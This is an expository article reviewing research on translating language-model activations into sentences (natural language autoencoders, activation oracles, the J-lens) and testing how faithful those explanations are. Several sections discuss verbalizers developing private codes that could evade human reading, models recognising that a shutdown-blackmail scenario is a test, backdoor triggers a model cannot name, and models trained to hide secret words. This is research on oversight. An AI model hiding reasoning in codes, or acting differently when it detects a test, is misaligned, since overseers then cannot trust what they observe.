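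The same models did far better when asked directly. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, emotion and morality. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these categories. Strengthening one of these internal features made a model mention more properties from the matching category.

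So the models contain much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely, so the way people ask is important for a translator. Someone who asks a model to describe a plan to close a village school may get a fluent account of budgets and bus routes that leaves out how the parents will feel. If she thinks to ask about the parents, she may get a good answer.

### Whether models converge, and on what

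In 2024, several researchers proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a single underlying reality. The researchers argue that pictures and text both record the same world, so networks that learn either of them well should arrive at the same structure. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a similar reason to expect shared concepts, but the Platonic hypothesis is mainly about how trained networks compare with one another.

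*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* supports the idea of a shared structure with evidence from models, children's concept learning, brain recordings and the perception of smells. Earlier, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reported that language models organise concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a large public database of facts. This is real agreement with people, but only about knowledge they write down, since people compile WikiData much as they write the text that models learn from. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the internal states of the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict odd-one-out choices that people had made from pictures. The model diverged from people on some dimensions that depend on vision.

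The experiments of Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that models converge on a different pattern from people's. In both of their tests with free answers, models from different companies were much more similar to one another than to people. Noise in the human data can't explain this, because two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. The models might resemble one another because they have all found the same structure in the world, or because their makers trained them on much the same text by much the same methods. Since shared training could also produce shared mistakes, the models' agreement doesn't show that their concepts are accurate.

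More capable models don't reliably match people's concepts more closely either. In the tests by Chlapanis and colleagues, they matched people better on ratings but not on free answers. E and colleagues cite earlier work on vision networks in which size and design had almost no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and training goal had a much larger effect. If that holds more widely, developers who want models with human-like concepts will have to train for them.

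Convergence between models could still help with translation, because a translator built for one model might need only small adjustments to work on the next. But someone would have to build the first one, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the structure that models share to match people's concepts.

### A concept missing from the human list

Odd-one-out tests and ratings start with words and objects that people chose, so they are poorly suited to finding concepts that only a machine has. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of such concepts in how human concepts relate to each other inside a network.

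In one thought experiment, a traveller believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. She expects that getting closer to one pole always takes her further from the other. Then she dives deep into the ocean and gets closer to both. Her two concepts now seem to contradict each other, until she adds a third, depth.

Parisini and colleagues call such a missing concept frustrating and give a simple rule for recognising one. Each pair among two known concepts and a third gets a plus if the two rise together, or a minus if one falls as the other rises. The three are frustrated if multiplying the signs gives a minus. The distances from the two poles get a minus with each other, and depth gets a minus with each of them, so the product is a minus. Since both distances move opposite to depth, they would be expected to rise together, but one falls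 as the other rises.

Each known concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and a sparse autoencoder, an automatic method, supplies candidates for a third concept. The frustration score of two known concepts comes from the candidate that contradicts them most strongly. If that candidate's similarity to one concept is 0.6 and to the other 0.5, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to directions that affect the network's prediction, especially when that prediction is uncertain. In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054), while an unweighted score didn't reliably distinguish them (p = 0.118).

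To measure the damage, they used concept bottleneck models, which have to score the concepts on a human list first and then base their prediction on those scores alone. Parisini and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the best accuracy available from the listed concepts is

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan √(K / U)

K is the strength of the useful information that can be recovered from the listed concepts, and U is the strength of everything else, including noise. Suppose U is 1 and the listed concepts contribute 4 to K. If the missing concept is unrelated to them, K stays at 4 and accuracy is 85.2%. If it is related and points to the same conclusion, K might rise to 7 and accuracy to 88.5%. If it is related but points to the opposite conclusion, K might fall to 3 and accuracy to 83.3%.

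Simulations with 600 artificial data sets were consistent with this. Concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concept contradicted the listed ones than when it supported them. Ordinary networks, which didn't have to use the list, did about equally well in both cases. This showed that the task was no harder when the concepts conflicted, so the incomplete list caused the bottleneck models' lower accuracy.

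In two tests on real data, Parisini and colleagues trained one model with two listed concepts and another with those two plus one missing from the list. The first task was to recognise sarcasm in a set of 28,000 news headlines. The listed concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing one was intensity, which rises with both. The second task was to tell photographs of gulls from photographs of terns. The listed concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the third concept lowered the frustration between the first two, which suggests that it changed how the model represented them.

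The evidence from real data is weak. Each comparison used ten pairs of training runs, and both gave p = 0.0488, the highest value below the usual 0.05 threshold that this test can give with ten pairs. The runs also shared most of their training data, so they weren't independent. Parisini and colleagues knew in advance which concept they had left out, but a doctor who got a high score for her own list of symptoms would learn only that it might be incomplete, and would still have to work out what was missing.

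## How a model's internal state is turned into sentences

Most ways of describing a model's activations have a fixed vocabulary, so they are poor at naming something the user hasn't thought of, such as a symptom missing from a doctor's list. Since about 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

### Fixed lists of labels

Kim's TCAV uses example pictures of a concept to find a direction in a model's activations, called a concept activation vector. It can therefore describe the model only in terms of concepts that people think to try.

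The logit lens needs no examples. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed list. After its last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a table of weights to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from an earlier layer and ranks the tokens by score. If "rabbit" ranks near the top halfway through the network, the activation there probably has something to do with rabbits.

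A sparse autoencoder builds its own list. Networks seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, by letting features share numbers. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe how an autoencoder tries to separate them:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, the Ws and bs are weights learned in training, and f is a simple function. z is a much longer list than h, with one entry for each feature, nearly all of them zero. For a French cake recipe, z might contain a 3, a 2 and about 262,000 zeros. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its entry in z.

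The features come without names. To label one, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of texts, pick out the passages where the feature is strongest, and ask another language model what those passages have in common. This repeats the "gavagai" problem. If the passages are all recipes for chocolate cake, the feature might stand for chocolate, for cake or for a list of ingredients. Meng and colleagues add that such labels can miss how a feature affects the model's output.

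Researchers tried to label features without the passages. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model and trained the model to write the label, using up to 48,000 labelled features. For an early layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the new labels agreed with existing ones for a little over half of the features in two samples of 1,000. For a much later layer, they agreed for only about a quarter. The existing labels came from the older method, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right.

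Even good labels would not show a translator how the concepts they name are related. "Nurse", "patient" and "afraid" could describe either a nurse who is afraid of a patient or a patient who is afraid of a nurse. A list of labels also has gaps, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the gaps in a sparse autoencoder's list are hard to predict.

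### Asking questions about an activation

A language model can learn to use ordinary sentences to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the model's input, add a question, and train the model to give the right answer.

Researchers control the conversation that the activation comes from so that they know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the data Pan and colleagues collected for a method called LatentQA. A user tells an assistant to put a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply, then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user. The answer, "with paradoxes about quantum mechanics", follows from the user's instruction, so researchers know it without interpreting the activation.

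Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. They found that an oracle answers better if it first trains on the simpler task of reproducing the text that came just before the activation. That task needs no human labels, because the text itself is the answer.

Oracles can learn to answer questions only where researchers already know the answers. Researchers can stage a conversation about paradoxes, but to teach an oracle to recognise a hacked camera, they would need activations that they knew represented the hacking. The vault's reporter has the same gap in its training.

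A researcher also has to think of the question, and the question can give away the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can guess from the wording alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One of these oracles, asked to explain an assistant's reply about bypassing electronic locks, made up a reason about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made such errors more common.

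### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, scores a description of an activation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The method requires no questions or known answers. Leaving information out of the description tends to make the reconstruction less accurate.

Anthropic starts from three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The activation verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a text explanation z. The activation reconstructor then produces an activation, AR(z), from z.

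The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It produces an explanation of four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which in the Claude models was usually about two thirds of the way through. It receives the explanation but not the original activation, and a final learned step converts its internal numbers into the rebuilt activation.

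Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The part between the bars is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Its squared length is the sum of the squared differences at each position in the list. E means the average over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer writes for them.

A loss is hard to judge alone, because it depends on how much the activations vary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the mean activation:

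FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose a very small model has activations of two numbers, and we record one for each of four texts. Their mean is (2, 2).

| Text | Activation | Rebuilt from the explanation | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Poem | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Court report | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | 1 | 4 |
| Football result | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
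| Average | | | 1 | 4 |

The FVE is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If the verbalizer wrote "some English text" every time, the reconstructor could do no better than answer (2, 2) every time. The average error would then be 4, and the FVE would be 0.

FVE measures how much of the activation is recovered in the reconstruction, not how much a reader learns. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". All the features together accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the fifteen features he had matched to particular names accounted for only 31%. This is one small experiment, but it shows that a nearly perfect reconstruction can depend mostly on features the researcher hasn't explained.

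### Learning to write the explanations

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, because it hasn't been trained on such input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of the truncated text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

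Claude Opus 4.5 writes the summaries from the text alone, without access to the activation, so they are educated guesses about what the target model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. One visible effect is that the verbalizer keeps the summaries' layout, short paragraphs with topic headings, for the rest of its training.

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, then improves on the guesses. The reward for an explanation is −‖h − AR(z)‖², so a smaller error gives a higher reward. Suppose the verbalizer writes two explanations for the cake recipe. From "a list of ingredients for a cake", the reconstructor produces (3, 2), and the reward is −1. From "something about food", it produces (2, 2), and the reward is −4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first. The reconstructor also learns to reconstruct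 the original activations more closely from the same explanations.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by about the same amount. The finished systems for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the reward stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

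The reward doesn't require the explanations to make sense to people, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start starts the pair with readable language, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from abandoning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the finished systems, though they think enough further training would probably produce one.

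The verbalizer could also earn a high reward by copying the text the target model just read, since a reconstructor with the whole text could recompute the activation. The 500-token limit prevents this for longer texts, but explanations still sometimes quote whole sentences. Parts of an explanation may therefore describe only the model's input, not anything the model worked out from it.

### A rhyme and a wrong language

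Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they applied the method to the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

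To check, they changed the explanation and looked for a change in the poem. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. Subtracting one rebuilt activation from the other gave a direction, Δ, that represents the edit. Errors that the two reconstructions share cancel out in the subtraction. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break:

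h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the activation. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time. Some failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a complete new plan.

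Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text changed nothing in Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5, where earlier work had shown which layer holds the plan. The method may therefore have read Opus 4.6 at a layer that matters less for the rhyme.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may have succeeded simply by making that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't name any number for it to repeat. However, the original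 behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In the other case, nobody knew what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the explanations kept mentioning that the user was probably Russian. The message included the word "vodka", but the explanations mentioned Russian before the model had reached that word. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

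They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply came up long before the reply began, while other foreign languages rarely came up, so the verbalizer was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

The pattern might have come from training examples in which the users' messages had been translated into English but the replies had been left in the original language. A model trained on those examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. The search is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer, although removing the examples and retraining the model would be a stricter test.

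An oracle would probably not have helped here, because it is unlikely that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model mistook an English speaker for a Russian. The researchers got the idea from the explanations and confirmed it through ordinary investigation. The explanations also contained false details, including quotations from text that didn't exist, so in both cases the researchers relied on recurring themes.

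### How much of the state can be put into words

In July 2026, another group at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which presents evidence that a model can put only a small part of its internal state into words. The paper draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, you can't report most of what your brain does, such as adjusting your posture while you read, but you can report something once it enters a shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can access. The researchers ask whether language models have a similar workspace, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

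To find such a part, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the table the model uses to score tokens, gives a ranking of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The logit lens is the same method without J. Using it means assuming that every layer encodes things in the same way, which is a poor assumption for earlier layers. The J-lens gives readable results at those layers, and the logit lens doesn't.

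In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-space component of an activation is the part that a few of these word directions can account for. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

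The J-space component of the model's representations is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's representations of various concepts and split each into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held about 93%. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another. With the two parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

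Some of this difference follows from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. More surprisingly, the same directions matter for reasoning that the model never writes down. In 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken step changed the answer to match in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the remainder but kept the J-space component fixed, the 28% fell to 6%.

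Other abilities hardly use the J-space. The model can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, so it must keep some track of line length. The J-lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model therefore used line length in both tasks, but held it in a reportable form only when asked.

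A word's absence from the J-lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. If the vault's owner finds neither "theft" nor "camera" in a reading, the AI may not be representing a theft, or it may handle thefts as automatically as it handles line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could likewise become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

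Anthropic's researchers made the measurements on Anthropic's own models. The work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions. A group at Tsinghua University has since applied the J-lens to five open models.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses a limitation of the J-lens, which can name only concepts that fit in a single token. The researchers gave a model a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole, but the J-lens can show only "black", which would also fit black coffee. Their method has the model generate longer phrases that begin with the tokens in the lens's reading, then compares each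 phrase with the activation.

The right phrase was in the top ten for 36.6% of 2,400 such sentences, or 54.5% with a related lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of the sentences in every model. Coming up with the concept was thus much harder than recognising it, which is also the difficulty with TCAV.

The 10% limit on the J-space applies to what the model is ready to say, not to what can be translated. A verbalizer describes the activation from outside, so its explanations can mention an unclosed bracket or the rhythm of a list, which the model may use without being ready to report. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 suggests that sentences can capture much more of an activation than the J-space does, although the two figures come from different models and were calculated differently.

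The comparison also shows why a high FVE can mislead. An explanation with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which is several times the variance the whole J-space accounts for. The reward weights each part of the activation by its size, so an explanation could describe a text's style and grammar well and still miss the one small component that determines the answer.

A verbalizer may be unable to describe some of the information in a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models secretly trained to misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. Such a model may be unable to name its trigger, even when other tools can detect it in the activations. Since the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the model it describes, it might be unable to name the trigger either.

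## How far those sentences can be trusted

A verbalizer can also make the opposite mistake and describe things the activation doesn't contain. It earns the same reward for a false sentence as for a true one if the reconstructor produces the same numbers from both. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model represents or computes. A confabulation is a specific false claim that is made up to fit.

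### Checking claims against the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation only in claims about the text the model was reading, which they could check. They ran the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out each checkable claim and compare it with the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, a claim might concern the theme (records of the Joseon dynasty), an entity (a figure named Jungjong) or a detail (a quotation).

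Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. Researchers who later tried the method on a smaller model report that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one explanation named a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage never mentioned.

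The share of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. This is surprising, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should favour true claims. But the difference only showed up on average, and the quality of the reconstruction is a weak indicator of whether any single claim is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. This supports their practice of reading explanations for recurring themes.

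All these figures concern the content of the passage. Anyone can check whether a passage mentions a king, but they can't tell from the passage whether the model was planning a rhyme. The verbalizer might be more or less accurate about the model's plans than about the passage's content.

### Looking for a private code

If the verbalizer's choice of words carried a hidden code for the reconstructor, rewording the explanations should break it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they removed contradictory claims or cut the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also remove information.

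Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on a published verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A model that had not trained with the pair rewrote explanations of 60 conversations while keeping their meaning. The typical rewrite did 2.1% as much damage as swapping in the explanation of a different conversation, while shuffling the same words did 15.2% as much. Denamganaï concludes that any private convention concerns word order, but a person reading English also relies on word order.

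About one rewrite in 20 did more than 25% as much damage, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may share tendencies that an unrelated reader would lack.

A harder test is to score explanations with an independent reconstructor, one that never trained with the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares these scores with those from the usual reconstructor, which did train with the verbalizer. An explanation that only the usual reconstructor could decode would score badly with the independent one.

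There is also evidence that these systems work beyond the exact model they were trained on. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied published verbalizers and reconstructors for four open models to fine-tuned versions, which are copies given further training, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For three of the four, light fine-tuning reduced FVE little or not at all. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the new training. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with heavy further training on code had changed too much for the method to work at all.

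*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a small Qwen model to describe activations from models in two other families, Llama and Gemma, after an adapter has converted them. The descriptions recover a good deal of information, although a model generally does better at describing its own activations. This shows that one model can learn to describe another's activations, but it doesn't show the stronger claim that one model's reconstructor can use another's descriptions.

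### Starting from false descriptions

A verbalizer first learns to write from guesses made by Claude. In the summer of 2026, a group of researchers corrupted those guesses to test how much they matter. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With uncorrupted guesses, their system reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

In the first experiment, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato the Elder. They chose it because nobody would expect Qwen to hold that view. If the sentence had remained after training, it would have shown that Claude's guesses could make Qwen seem to hold a view it didn't. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but the reward stage removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps,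 about 12% of that stage. The sentence was always the same, so it gave the reconstructor no information.

They then tried something harder to remove by having Claude add fond metaphors about Carthage to the guesses. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6%. At the end, two of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, both without affection, and one of those was about a graduate of Carthage College.

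In the third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to make every guess implausible. Claude mostly did, though it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Once training was done, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 split explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judge each claim.

| | Plausible guesses | Implausible guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the reward stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
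| FVE after the reward stage | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the reward stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the reward stage | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up rebuilding activations almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Even the better one was nearly always wrong, and the reward stage had made it worse. Training removed the remarks about Carthage because they didn't help with reconstruction, but it put no comparable pressure on falsehoods that did.

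The researchers suggest two possible reasons. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small true part of each explanation. The last paragraph usually describes the final token of the text. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the others has little effect. When the researchers trained a system on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

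The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. Suppose the verbalizer describes every cake recipe as a treatise on shipbuilding. The reconstructor can then learn that "shipbuilding" stands for cakes and still rebuild the activation well. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained only on another model's favourite numbers also picks up that model's favourite animal.

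A code of this kind would be hard to catch by rewording. "A treatise on shipbuilding" still refers to shipbuilding when translated into French, so the translated explanation would work as well as the original. The paraphrase tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but they provide little evidence about whether the reconstructor has learned to interpret false statements.

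It is unclear how far these results apply to larger systems, because they come from one small, rather old model and a small set of documents. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims, although its FVE of 0.61 is lower than that of either system in the table. A larger model may therefore confabulate less, but we can't tell from its FVE whether it does.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

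Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld (2026) use this example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* to separate two things a description can do. The first half identifies the activation, and the second half explains what the activation does. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", would leave the score about the same. They compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't show what the suspect did that night.

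Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the poem, which could be counted as a test passed by descriptions of what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word changed the activation. But the researchers learned what the activation does by intervening on the model and reading the new poem. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong word that happened to lead to the same activation.

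Denamganaï tested a related idea, that an explanation can show which activation it describes without showing which claims about it are true. He gave each candidate explanation c of an activation h the score

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

AR(c) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from c. The score is 1 if AR(c) points in the same direction as h, and 0 if the two are at right angles.

Denamganaï first compared the verbalizer's explanations of 40 conversations with explanations of other conversations. The matching explanations won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each explanation, such as replacing trademark compliance with copyright compliance. The originals won only 60.2% of comparisons with these altered versions, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations in this second test, the uncertainty range is 47% to 73%, so the result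 is compatible with guessing.

Changing one claim in an explanation moved the rebuilt activation about 0.06 degrees further from the real one. Lightly rewording the explanation while keeping every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further, and using an explanation of a different conversation moved it 23.86 degrees further. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to light rewording than to one false claim.

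Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. That is doubtful, because in the experiments with corrupted guesses, even the better verbalizer for the same model got most of its claims wrong. If "trademark" was already a confabulation, swapping it for "copyright" replaces one false claim with another, and the score has no reason to fall. The result still shows that readers can't use the score to decide which version to believe, but it may be weaker evidence of how the reconstructor handles true claims.

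The verbalizer may also add conclusions of its own, because it is a complete language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of the method. For example, if an activation represents flour, yeast and a hot oven, the verbalizer might write that the user is a home baker, even though the target model never drew that conclusion. A linear probe is much simpler, so it is less able to add conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is also less able to do so than a model given the whole conversation, because it receives only one activation.

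### Does the model know it is being tested?

These objections matter most when the explanation is about something nobody can observe. Developers test how models behave in invented situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations described the situation as a constructed scenario meant to manipulate it.

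Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't look up what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief. They took explanations at 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware. In seven of those 10 sets, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, two counted as aware, and both were about designing tests.

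They also took the difference between the model's activations when it had been told it was being tested and when it hadn't. Adding this difference to the activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the test questions to sound more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of these effects were small enough to be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they doubt that the results show a belief about being tested. A state that represents "this prompt sounds artificial" or "this looks like an exam question" would respond in the same way to all three changes. The developers advise checking an explanation by another method before trusting it, but Šekrst and Geld point out that other methods are scarcest for hidden beliefs and goals, which are what people most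 want to use the tool for.

The rates are also hard to interpret as amounts. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it does. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed in its own words, partly because sampling 50 random points can easily miss one remark in a long answer.

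### Secret words

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a model to hide something they already know, such as the secret word in the Taboo models of Cywiński and colleagues. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers made for four original models to copies trained to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations named the copy's hidden word at 14% to 27% of text positions, and a word hidden by another copy at no more than 2.8%.

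The three copies of each original model read the same text. A verbalizer that only guessed at the text and repeated it would have given the same answer for all three, so the secret word must have come from the activations.

To find the secret word, Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave a fine-tuned copy of a model and its original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbalizer describe the result. For most copies, the descriptions included the word. It often appeared at tokens before the user's message, so the copy didn't need to write anything or receive a revealing question.

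The researchers had first checked that a verbalizer can describe the result of this sort of arithmetic. Given the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman", its description should mention a queen. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. When tested on seven words it hadn't trained on, Qwen2.5-7B's verbalizer named the word in 35.8% of its descriptions, up from 9.2%, and rarely named the wrong secret word. Gemma 3 12B's verbalizer improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

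The same researchers also ran a test that is harder to score than finding a secret word, using models that had learned broad bad behaviour from a narrow set of examples, such as risky financial advice. An AI auditor tried to work out what had changed in the models. Its average grade was 2.67 out of 5 when it read the descriptions of the differences, 3.18 with activation oracles, 3.55 with a method that needs no training, and 1.80 without access to activations. The descriptions usually opened with remarks about style, such as "blog-style article tone", and the auditor tended to mistake these for the main finding.

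### Tests closer to a real audit

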